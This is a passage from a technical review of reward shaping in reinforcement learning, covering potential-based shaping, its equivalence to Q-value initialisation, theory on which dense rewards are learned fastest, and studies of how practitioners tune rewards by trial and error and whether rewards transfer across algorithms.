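The proof requires the potential to be zero when an episode ends, and designers often overlook this. Suppose the potential is the cell number, from 0 to 9, and the designer sets it to zero at the goal. Episodes stop after 100 steps, but the designer doesn't set the potential to zero at a timeout. A robot that starts in cell 0 and walks to the goal gains nothing overall from shaping, because the last step cancels what it gained on the way, so its return is the task's 0.91. If the robot instead waits in cell 9 until time runs out, it gets γ¹⁰⁰ × 9, or about 3.3, from shaping, so the best policy is now to stop one cell short of the goal.

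Grześ (2017) fixed this problem by giving every terminal state a potential of zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also apply this fix to timeouts. In the example, the robot would then lose 9 on its last step, and its shaping rewards would add up to zero. Programs that treat a timeout as an interruption should not set the potential to zero, because the value estimate they add is already lower by Φ and this would subtract Φ twice.

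Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode gives all episodes that miss the goal the same return, whether the robot ended in cell 9 or never left cell 0. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives this as a reason to keep nonzero potentials there, accepting a possible change in the best policy in exchange for faster learning.

Potential-based shaping therefore gives little guidance to an algorithm that learns only from complete returns. It helps algorithms that update each estimate from the next one, because they can use a shaping reward before later terms cancel it. Shaping has no effect on GRPO when GRPO compares total rewards, because it adds the same constant to the total for every answer to a prompt.

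### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping term is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the potential in use at step k. In other words, the amount the program subtracts when the agent leaves a state must match the amount it added when the agent arrived. If a cell has a potential of 5 when the robot enters and the designer raises it to 7 before the robot leaves, the program must still subtract 5. Subtracting 7 would penalise the robot for having visited the cell.

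*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep revising its potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma cautions that the proof covers a potential that follows a schedule or depends on information included in the state. If the potential depends on the agent's own network or stored experience, the guarantee applies to a larger problem whose states include those things too, and the best policy in the original task may change.

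Stored experience causes a more practical problem. Many programs save each step and learn from it again later, when the potential may have changed. Suppose the robot stepped from cell 4 to cell 5 when the potential was minus the distance, and the designer has since doubled all the potentials. If the program updates the arrival term but keeps the old departure term, the reward for this step becomes 0.99 × (−10) + 6 = −3.9, a large penalty for moving in the right direction. If it updates both terms, the reward is 0.99 × (−10) + 12 = 2.1.

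Updating both terms gives a valid potential-based reward at that moment. Each revision leaves the best policy the same but changes the values that the network has to learn, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will keep up with those changes.

### Shaping as a starting guess

Potential-based shaping can have the same effect as giving the agent better initial estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves this for Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the return from taking an action in a state. Suppose one agent starts with every Q-value at zero and receives the task reward plus shaping rewards. Another receives only the task reward, but its Q-values in each state start at that state's potential. If both agents have the same experiences, they make identical updates.

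Suppose the potential is minus the distance, and both agents step from cell 4 to cell 5 for the first time. The first agent receives 1.05, and its estimates are all zero, so its prediction error is 1.05. The second agent receives nothing, but its estimates are −6 in cell 4 and −5 in cell 5, so its error is 0.99 × (−5) + 6, which is also 1.05. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the agents behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values. Most common rules do this, including always taking the action with the highest Q-value, or doing so except for an occasional random action.

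An agent that stores its Q-values in a table therefore doesn't need shaping rewards, because the designer can use the potential as the initial Q-values. This equivalence doesn't carry over to a neural network, which has no table to fill in, and where an update for one state also changes the predictions for others. It also fails if the potential changes during training, or if the agent's choices depend on the absolute size of its Q-values.

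Even so, the equivalence explains why adding a constant to every nonterminal potential affects the agent's early learning, though it can't change the best policy. The theorem alone would not predict this early effect. The table below shows it for three potentials in the corridor, all zero at the goal. The final column includes the task reward of 1.

| Potential | Forward from cell 4 | Stand still in cell 4 | Back from cell 4 | Enter the goal from cell 9 |
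|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance | +1.05 | +0.06 | −0.93 | +2 |
| Cell number | +0.95 | −0.04 | −1.03 | −8 |
| Cell number ÷ 10 | +0.095 | −0.004 | −0.103 | +0.1 |

All three potentials leave the best policy unchanged, but they affect learning differently. Suppose the agent's Q-values start at zero. With the first potential, an agent that stands still gets a small positive reward, so standing still looks better than the moves it hasn't tried. With the second, the agent's first arrival at the goal looks very bad. Only the third immediately makes every good step look good and every bad step look bad.

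Müller and Kudenko turned this idea into a rule. The first time an agent takes an action, its Q-value rises if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀, where Q₀ is the starting Q-value. To make this threshold line up with changes in potential, they add b/(γ − 1) to every nonterminal potential, which adds b to the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode. They choose

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where r is the usual task reward for a step. If r is zero, this shifts the potentials by −Q₀ and so cancels the starting values.

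The rule was tested on a grid where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one, and the potential was based on distance to the goal. The starting values tried were −1, 0 and 1. When the only task reward was 1 at the goal, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting value. Even a mismatch of 1 prevented this, although following the potential led straight to the goal.

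The rule worked less reliably when the task reward was −1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.95 and starting values of zero, the rule lowers the potentials by 20, so the shaping reward for ending an episode, even by running out of time, rises by 20. Some of the five runs found the goal quickly, while others got stuck returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out.

Müller and Kudenko also tried the shift with DQN on two standard control tasks, with ten runs for each setting. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step, values of b at or below zero beat training without shaping, while values above zero led to almost complete failure. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses 1 per step, the agent learned reliably only with b at 0 or 1. It did best with 1, as the rule predicts. In these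 small tasks, a change that had no effect on the best policy could still determine whether a neural network learned it.

If the agent can take very small steps, adding a constant to the potential cannot ensure that every step toward the goal earns a positive shaping reward and every step away earns a negative one. Suppose a robot is 6 metres from its target, the potential is minus the distance in metres, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the robot drifts back 3 centimetres, it earns 0.99 × (−6.03) + 6, or about +0.03. If a constant is added to make the potentials positive, small steps forward earn a penalty instead. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially with progress. With their base of 32, the same discount factor and progress measured from 0 to 1, any step that gains more than about 0.3% of the full range earns a positive shaping reward.

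### Broader families of safe rewards

*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the guarantee still holds if the potential depends on all the states visited so far, which lets a designer reward subgoals. For example, the corridor robot's potential could rise from 0 to 0.5 once it has visited cell 5. The robot would earn 0.495 on first entering that cell, then lose 0.005 on each later step and 0.5 at the end. These discounted rewards add up to zero over the episode, unlike an ordinary subgoal bonus.

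If the potential also depends on the agent's action, the shaping term becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a is the current action and a′ the next one. This lowers the Q-values of different actions in the same state by different amounts. To choose the right action, the agent must add Φ(s, a) back to each Q-value before comparing them, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues used action-dependent potentials in a method for converting any reward into a potential-based one. Behboudian and colleagues later found that this conversion could change the best policy, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). They instead reduced the shaping rewards to zero by the end of training, which removes any lasting distortion.

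Much of the recent work concerns intrinsic motivation, meaning extra rewards for things like reaching unfamiliar states. Such rewards seldom have the potential-based form, and they can distract an agent from its task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts them into potential-based rewards and adjusts the last step so that no term is left over. A more general method, which Bahrpeyma reviews under the name Generalized Reward Matching, lets the designer add almost any bonus as long as the program subtracts it in full before the episode ends. The deduction has to allow for discounting, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 requires a deduction of about 1.11 ten steps later.

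Taking back every bonus can also remove much of its benefit in a long game. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* changes a bonus only when it would make a worse action look as good as the best one, according to the agent's value estimates. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, this method preserved the benefit of intrinsic motivation, while the earlier corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus. But the guarantee is weaker in practice because the value estimates may be wrong early in training, when the agent most needs guidance.

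### Which potential should the designer choose?

The theorem shows which rewards are safe to add, but not whether a particular one will help. A potential of zero everywhere is safe but has no effect. In the U-shaped corridor, a potential based on straight-line distance is also safe, even though it penalises the first five steps of the correct route.

Brown University's slides say that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but that the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same. Training may still end before the agent finds this policy, as happened in many of Müller and Kudenko's runs. Robotics is a large exception to the slides' claim that the theorem changed how everybody does shaping. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that robot designers have mostly kept to ordinary shaping, and that most tests of potential-based shaping used grid worlds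 or other low-dimensional systems.

In theory, the ideal potential Φ(s) is the optimal value function, which is the return the best policy would earn from s. With this potential, the best action in every state has an expected shaped reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative expected reward. In the corridor, the potential is 0.951 in cell 4 and 0.961 in cell 5. Stepping right from cell 4 earns 0.99 × 0.961 − 0.951 = 0, and stepping left immediately loses about 0.019. The robot no longer has to plan ahead, because it can find the best policy by trying each action once in each cell.

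Even this potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko gave it to an agent on a 25-by-25 grid. When the Q-values started at 0, the agent soon found a good route, though its performance took much longer to settle. When they started at −1 or 1, it failed to learn a good route within 100,000 steps. With a starting value of −1, almost any action the agent tried ended up with a higher Q-value than the untried ones, so the agent tended to repeat whatever it had tried first. With a starting value of 1, each action's Q-value fell once the agent tried it, so the agent had to work through all the actions, often several times.

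The larger difficulty is that the agent is supposed to learn the optimal value function, so a designer who could write it down would already have solved the task. The practical advice is to approximate it, as Ng, Harada and Russell did in their experiments. In one, the agent crossed a grid where each move went as intended 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that each attempted move would bring the agent about 0.8 cells closer to the goal, so they set the potential to minus the estimated number of remaining steps, which is the distance divided by 0.8. In another, the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order, and they based the potential on an estimate of the remaining steps given the number of flags already collected.

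Both estimates depended on knowing the layout and roughly how long each part of the task would take. The theorem doesn't show how to obtain that knowledge, though researchers have proved some results about which potentials speed up learning, and others have generated potentials from formal descriptions of a task. The theorem's only protection against a bad guess about the value function is that an agent can still recover by learning for long enough.

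## Does theory say which dense rewards are learned fastest?

Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy the same, but a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow, as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out. We therefore have to ask separately which of the rewards that share a best policy an agent will learn from fastest. Bahrpeyma's review lists only a few partial answers.

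### The action gap and the effective horizon

The action gap in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. In the corridor, with a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, stepping right from cell 0 is worth 0.914, and bumping into the wall is worth 0.904 because it wastes one step. The gap is about 0.009, so an error of 0.005 in each estimate can make the wrong action look better.

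The effective horizon is how far ahead an agent must look to tell from the rewards which action is right. If the corridor robot also earns 0.1 for each step forward and loses 0.1 for each step back, it needs to look only one step ahead. Bahrpeyma reports that Laud and DeJong (2003) counted the decisions between an action and an informative reward, and showed that when this number is small, learning time grows polynomially with the size of a critical region rather than the size of the whole environment.

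Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, measured the horizon with a "subjective discount". This is the lowest discount factor for which the reward favours the intended policy both at that factor and at every factor from there up to the agent's own. The agent keeps its usual discount factor. A low subjective discount means only that the reward would also have favoured the intended policy if the agent had looked less far ahead.

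### Ten million random rewards

Sowerby and colleagues tested these ideas on a small textbook grid in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid lava. Each move goes the intended way 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. They fixed a target policy, then generated about 10 million reward functions by giving every cell a random reward between −1 and 1. Only about 5,000 of these, or 0.05%, made the target policy the best one.

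They then trained a Q-learning agent on each of the 5,000 correct rewards for 10,000 steps and counted the steps on which the agent's preferred action matched the target policy. The counts varied widely, although all the rewards lead to the same behaviour in the end. Rewards with a low subjective discount were usually learned faster.

Random search found subjective discounts of about 0.55 at best. Sowerby and colleagues did better with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. It applies here because the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights depend on how often and how soon the policy reaches each state. The program chooses the rewards R and a number δ to

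maximise δ, subject to Q(s, target action) ≥ Q(s, any other action) + δ and −1 ≤ R ≤ 1.

The first constraint must hold in every state, at both the real discount factor and a chosen lower one. Without the limits on R, multiplying all rewards by ten would make the gap ten times larger but the task no easier.

On the grid, the program reduced the subjective discount to almost zero. Its rewards were −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for lava, compared with −0.04, 1 and −1 in the textbook. Over 100,000 steps, the agent preferred the correct action 88,364 times with the computed rewards and 83,666 times with the textbook ones, so it made about 29% fewer mistakes with the computed rewards.

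But when Sowerby and colleagues ran the program for a range of subjective discounts, an intermediate value, rather than the lowest, gave the fastest learning. They suspect that the intermediate value acts as a kind of regularisation, but their theory doesn't predict the best value, so a designer would still have to find it by experiment.

### Why a cost per step speeds up learning

The oldest result on learning speed compares two simple rewards, 1 for reaching the goal or −1 for every step until the agent gets there. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied how long Q-learning takes to reach a goal when actions have predictable effects. With the goal reward and all estimates starting at zero, this time can grow exponentially with the number of states. With the step penalty, it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times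 the square of the number of states.

In the corridor with only a goal reward, every estimate stays at zero until the robot first succeeds, so it chooses directions at random and takes 110 steps on average to reach cell 10. With a step cost, the estimate for each action it tries drops below zero, so untried actions look better. If the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate and replaces old estimates completely with new ones, it reaches cell 10 in 30 steps, even if it breaks every tie by going left. If the goal is at cell 20, it needs 60 steps instead of an average of 420. The difference is even larger if each wrong step sends the robot back to cell 0, because the average time when choosing at random then roughly doubles with each extra cell.

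A step cost is equivalent to a large goal reward combined with optimistic starting estimates. Suppose the corridor's goal is worth 100 and every other cell has a potential of 100. Each ordinary step then earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1, and the final step earns 100 − 100 = 0, which are the rewards of a step cost. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent behaves as if it received only the goal reward but started with every estimate at 100, the most any action can be worth. This fits the later finding in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) that changing the initial values also makes the worst case polynomial.

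The proof covers only agents that store values in a table. A neural network's estimates for untried actions shift whenever it learns about other states, so they may not stay optimistic. A penalty for each step can also make quitting attractive, as in the corridor example with the hatch.

Sowerby and colleagues repeated the comparison on a chain of 60 states with a discount factor of 0.95. The smallest action gap was 0.0024 with a goal reward, 0.0485 with a step cost and 0.0509 with both, the combination selected by the linear program. The step cost's gap is 20 times the goal reward's because 1/(1 − 0.95) is 20. The agent learned at similar speeds with the step cost and the combination, and more slowly with the goal reward alone, which is consistent with these gaps.

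### Equal, rising and jagged rewards

Sowerby and colleagues then placed a subgoal at every third state of the chain, 19 in all. In one design, each subgoal gave −0.7, other states gave −1 and the goal gave 1. The agent learned more slowly with these subgoals than with only the step cost and the goal reward. In another design, the linear program set each subgoal's reward separately, and the rewards rose towards the goal. Sowerby and colleagues compare these rewards to an annual pay rise. This design lowered the subjective discount from 0.9510 to 0.8232, and the agent learned faster than with either alternative.

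Equal rewards were slow in this experiment because they made walking to the goal barely better than shuttling forever between the first subgoal and the next state. From the first subgoal, the discounted return is about −17.03 for walking and −17.08 for shuttling. Just past that subgoal, the return for going on is less than 0.005 higher than for stepping back. A subgoal reward of −0.9 would have widened the difference between walking and shuttling to about 0.8. The experiment therefore compares optimised rising rewards with equal rewards that are close to the point where equal rewards stop working, and it doesn't show that equal rewards are always slow.

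When the linear program could set a separate reward for every state, the subjective discount fell to 0.2128 and the resulting reward was jagged. A steady ramp from −1 to 0 along the chain could rise by only about 0.017 per state, but a jagged reward can rise much more steeply, drop back and rise again while staying within its limits. All the intermediate rewards were negative, so the agent gained nothing by lingering.

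This conflicts with the advice to make rewards smooth, but the conflict may not extend to neural networks. A table holds a separate estimate for each state, so jumps between neighbouring states do no harm, whereas a network has to fit all the states with one function. Sowerby and colleagues didn't test a network. They tested another reward that was nonzero in every state but had an action gap near zero, and the agent learned much more slowly from it, so density alone doesn't explain the improvement.

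There is also evidence that the size of the action gap is the wrong thing to measure when a network estimates the values. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) investigated why low discount factors work badly with sparse rewards. It tested and rejected two explanations, that the gaps are too small and that they are too small relative to the values. It proposed instead that the gaps vary too much between states. In the corridor with a goal reward, the gap in cell 9 is about twice the gap in cell 0 when the discount factor is 0.99, but 768 times as large when the discount factor is 0.5.

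### Ranking states into tiers

The linear program needs a complete model of the environment. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Tiered Reward*, call this impractical and propose a rule that needs only a ranking. The designer sorts the states into k tiers, from worst to best, and gives each tier a reward such that

r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … < rₖ/(1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0.

In other words, the penalty for one step in a tier must be larger than the total penalty for staying forever in the next tier up. The agent therefore tries to move up quickly and avoid falling back.

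Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is at least as good at both reaching the goal early and avoiding the worst states, whatever the time limit, and better at one of them. Sensible-looking rewards often fail to produce such a policy. When they sampled 1,000 rewards for the lava grid that ranked lava below ordinary cells and ordinary cells below the goal, 90.5% led to a policy that wasn't Pareto-optimal. But the rule doesn't let the designer choose among Pareto-optimal policies, such as a cautious one and a fast one.

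The evidence that tiered rewards speed up learning comes from experiments, not a proof. Agents learned faster with tiered rewards than with a step cost plus a goal reward on several grids, and also when PPO learned three navigation tasks from images. Tiered rewards also beat potential-based shaping that used the tiers as potentials, partly because the shaping reward was positive when the agent stayed within a tier, which discourages exploration when value estimates start at zero. Optimistic starting estimates made the comparison fairer, and the agent still learned faster with the tiered reward on the grid where it collects flags.

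The rewards grow very quickly in magnitude. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the smallest penalty set to 0.1, five tiers have rewards of 0, −0.1, −10.1, −1,010.1 and −101,010.1. Rescaling these to between −1 and 0 gives the second-best tier a reward of about −0.000001, which a network can hardly distinguish from the goal's 0.

In FourRooms, where the agent has to find gaps between rooms, five tiers worked best and each further increase made learning worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the loss of precision. Their explanation is doubtful, because they lowered the discount factor to 0.5 for these runs to reduce the problem. By their formula, the smallest penalty among nine tiers would then be about 1/255 of the largest. Whatever the cause, the designer has to find the right number of tiers by experiment or from knowledge of the task.

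### Subgoals that the agent can reach only once

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, proved a more precise result for subgoals that the agent can visit only once per episode. They counted sweeps of value iteration, which updates every state's value at once from those of its neighbours. With a reward only at the goal, the agent needs as many sweeps as there are steps from start to goal. If every route passes through the same subgoals in the same order, it needs only as many sweeps as there are steps in the longest stretch between consecutive subgoals, counting the start and goal as endpoints. In the corridor, such subgoals at cells 3 and 6 would cut the number of sweeps from ten to four.

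This result assumes that actions have predictable outcomes and that all subgoals give equal reward. It also measures computation, not how much experience an agent needs to learn. Value iteration is given the environment's rules, whereas a learning agent must visit the subgoals to discover that they give reward. Zhai and colleagues found similar gains with Q-learning and several deep learning algorithms, but the proof doesn't cover them.

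If there are several routes with different subgoals, the agent may reach the goal sooner in training but no longer take the shortest path. The guarantee that it heads for the nearest subgoal also requires γ + γʰ < 1, where γ is the discount factor and h is the smallest number of steps between subgoals. Subgoals must therefore be at least 22 steps apart when γ is 0.9, and at least 459 when γ is 0.99. Zhai and colleagues note that subgoals often work even when these conditions aren't met.

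Their experiment with *Pac-Man* shows why it matters that a subgoal can be rewarded only once. The agent received 10 for winning and −10 for losing, and they varied the rewards for eating a food pellet and for surviving a step. The table gives the share of games won after training with Q-learning.

| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | After 500 episodes | After 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
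| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 12.9% |

Rewarding the agent for eating pellets mainly sped up learning, since it eventually won nearly as often without that reward. Rewarding it for surviving made it dodge the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost usually caught it in the end.

### Starting from a rough value function

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves how much a designer's rough estimate of each state's value can help. It assumes that the true optimal value is never more than β times the estimate, Ṽ. Its algorithm uses Ṽ to set the size of its exploration bonuses and caps every learned value at βṼ, instead of adding a shaping reward in the usual way.

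The cap lets the agent rule out whole regions. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 60, and another action earns nothing immediately and leads to a second state with an estimated value of 30. If β is 1.5, the second state is worth at most 45, so the agent soon stops going there and never explores the states beyond it. If β is 2.5, the limit is 75 and the agent can't rule the action out.

The proof bounds the regret, which is the total return the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Apart from constants and logarithms, the main term is

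H × β × Ṽmax × √(S × A × T),

where H is the length of an episode, Ṽmax the largest estimate, S the number of states the agent can't rule out, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. Ruling out half the states lowers this term by about 29%. Since it is an upper bound, the actual saving may be larger or smaller.

In small simulated mazes, the method helped most when the agent started in the middle of a corridor and could rule out one side. It helped much less when there was only one way to go. Gupta and colleagues made their estimates by multiplying each true optimal value by a random factor, so the experiments don't show where a designer would get such estimates. They can find β during training, but not Ṽ. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (Halconruy, 2025) addresses how to learn the shaping function itself.

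### The fastest reward depends on the learner

The starting point of training also matters, as it did in Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments. They also used the agent's initial estimates to derive limits on the size of a potential. If those estimates are zero and the only task reward is 1 at the goal, every potential on the way to the goal should lie between 0 and 1. The limits concern only the agent's first updates, so they don't predict total training time.

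For language models, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that policy-gradient training is slow if the reward varies little across the answers the model currently gives. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but scores them all between 0.50 and 0.51 may therefore train the model more slowly than a less accurate one with a wider spread of scores. The same reward model may spread its scores widely for one model's answers and narrowly for another's, so different starting models need different reward models.

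*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) builds this dependence into the design. A teacher who knows the optimal policy and its values chooses rewards to maximise "informativeness", a measure of how much they speed up the agent's progress towards optimal behaviour. The rewards must also preserve the optimal policy and be easy to interpret. An adaptive version recalculates them as the agent's policy changes. In a small grid of rooms, it gave different rewards to agents that started with different policies. The other main test used a line segment where the agent must pick up a key before going to the goal.

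The newest theory comes from Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*. They solved a model in which an agent chooses a series of velocities and, at the end, earns a Gaussian reward for stopping near a target, minus a penalty for effort. "Spatial" sparsity means that few endpoints earn much reward, and "temporal" sparsity means that the reward comes only after many actions. Learning time grows exponentially with the square of the initial distance from the target. With distance measured in widths of the effective target, which includes the spread of the agent's exploration, their formula gives the following times to get within a tenth of a width.

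| Initial distance (widths) | Learning time relative to one width |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 86 |
| 5 | about 4,600 |

The number of time steps had no such effect. The agent first learned to reach the target, then straightened its path to save effort. If this holds more widely, designers should worry less about rewarding the agent at every step and more about providing reward in the places where an untrained agent ends up.

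But the model leaves out much of what makes delayed rewards hard. It describes the average update over very many episodes, so it has no sampling noise. In practice, a single reward after hundreds of actions gives a noisy estimate of each action's effect, and a dense reward can reduce that noise. The model's agent also chooses all its actions in advance, with separate parameters for every time step. Vastola and Rajan say they don't expect the model to explain sparse rewards in every environment.

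They also show that the agent can avoid the exponential slowdown by exploring widely along the line to the target when it is far away, and less as it gets closer. The learning time then grows only with the cube of the distance. Starting five widths away takes about 27 times as long as starting one width away. But the designer has to know where the target is relative to the agent's current endpoint to set the exploration this way.

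### What the designer must already know

A method would have to start from information that a designer usually has. The table compares the main proposals on this point.

| Proposal | Knowledge required | Where researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Step cost | When the agent has reached the goal | 60-state chain |
| Linear program | Target policy and full transition model | Small grid, 60-state chain |
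| Tiers | Ranking of states | Grids, 90-state chain, three image-based navigation tasks |
| One-way subgoals | Subgoals on the way to the goal that can pay only once | *Pac-Man*, small navigation tasks |
| Rough value function | Estimate of every state's optimal value | Small mazes |
| Informativeness with a teacher | Optimal policy and its values | Small grid, line segment with a key |
| Matched exploration | Direction and distance to the target | Solvable pursuit model |

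The linear program and the teacher's informativeness criterion come closest to calculating a reward that is learned quickly, but both require the policy that training is supposed to find. They are useful for studying rewards on tasks that researchers have already solved. Step costs and tiers require much less information, but a step cost doesn't guide the agent towards the goal, and tiers don't guarantee fast learning.

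Even shaping with the optimal value function may not reliably help a deep learning algorithm. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) trained PPO on a trading game with a known exact solution, using the optimal value function as the potential. In theory, the shaped reward should have immediately reflected how good each action was. The paper compared the shaped and original rewards in five pairs of runs, with the same initial network and market data within each pair. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and only three of the five pairs improved. It also increased the variation in reward from step to step by about 75%. Five pairs are too few to rule out a real benefit, but a designer with only a rough guess at the value function has even less reason to expect a reliable one.

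## How do practitioners choose rewards, and does a good choice carry over?

Designers can seldom predict from theory which reward will work, so they mostly find out by training an agent. They propose a reward, train a policy on it, watch what the agent does, revise the reward and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) calls this loop iterative reward design and mentions its nickname, "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent. The loop can produce a reward that works with one algorithm, one group of settings and one version of the task, but researchers have only recently begun to test whether the same reward works elsewhere.

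### What designers report

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars and examined ten of them closely, mostly by writing to their authors. The authors who explained how they chose their rewards, covering eight papers, had all started with a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that ended an episode.

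Tuning by trial and error tends to remove faults that the designer can see, such as driving in circles. Knox and colleagues looked for other faults by comparing the returns for two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives halfway to its destination and crashes, and one in which it stays parked. Suppose a reward gives one point for each percent of the route covered and subtracts 20 for a collision. Crashing halfway then earns 30 and staying parked earns 0. Of the nine rewards that allowed this calculation, seven gave the crash a higher return.

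The other two rewards scored staying parked higher, but they still made very risky driving worthwhile. If a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway earns −50, then driving is worthwhile as long as the car completes more than five trips per crash, which means crashing less than once every 55 kilometres. By the review's rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine rewards would make driving worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

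Early in training, a realistic collision penalty could teach a car to stay where it is, much like the robot that rotated in place to avoid crashing. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

Trial and error is common outside driving too. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year. Of these, 22 (92%) had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To judge a reward, 18 had watched the trained agent and 15 had plotted some measure of performance, but only two had scored example episodes. Fifteen had used someone else's reward as a first draft, so it matters whether rewards carry over.

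### Five thousand rewards for one small task

Booth and colleagues tested this in Hungry Thirsty, a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for one step. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

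A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The task metric corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues tried nine values between −1 and 1 for each number and dropped combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained a Q-learning agent on each reward ten times, for 2,000 episodes, and counted the steps without hunger over the whole of training, so the count reflects both how fast the agent learned and how well it performed by the end.

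They then changed the learning context, meaning the combination of algorithm, hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) and environment. They call a reward overfitted if it does better than some other reward in the context where the designer tuned it, but worse than that other reward across a wider range of contexts.

Some rewards were extremely sensitive to the discount factor. With [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], the agent averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at 0.8 but only about 13,000 at 0.99. A likely reason is that value estimates take much longer to settle at 0.99 if they start near zero, because a reward of −1 on nearly every step pushes them towards −100, compared with −5 at 0.8.

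Booth and colleagues measured how common such changes were by ranking the rewards in each context and comparing the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They compared algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards because deep learning takes longer. The algorithms were Q-learning, PPO, DDQN (a refinement of DQN) and A2C (an older relative of PPO). The last column converts tau into the chance that two randomly chosen rewards keep the same order, ignoring ties.

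| Contexts compared | Rewards | Kendall's tau | Chance of same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
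| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

The better of two rewards in one context was therefore only slightly more likely than not to be the better one in another. The rankings were most similar between PPO and A2C, which are closely related algorithms. For both, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric with no shaping.

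Despite the low correlations, a reward can still carry over to some new contexts. The reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] came first in the original search at a discount factor of 0.99. When Booth and colleagues retrained agents on it 1,000 times in each context, the agents averaged about 98,000 steps without hunger at 0.99, 107,000 at 0.8 and 101,000 at 0.5. It beat the original winner at 0.8, which averaged 88,000, and slightly beat the one at 0.5. But at the higher learning rate it averaged only 54,000, compared with 77,000 for the winner there.

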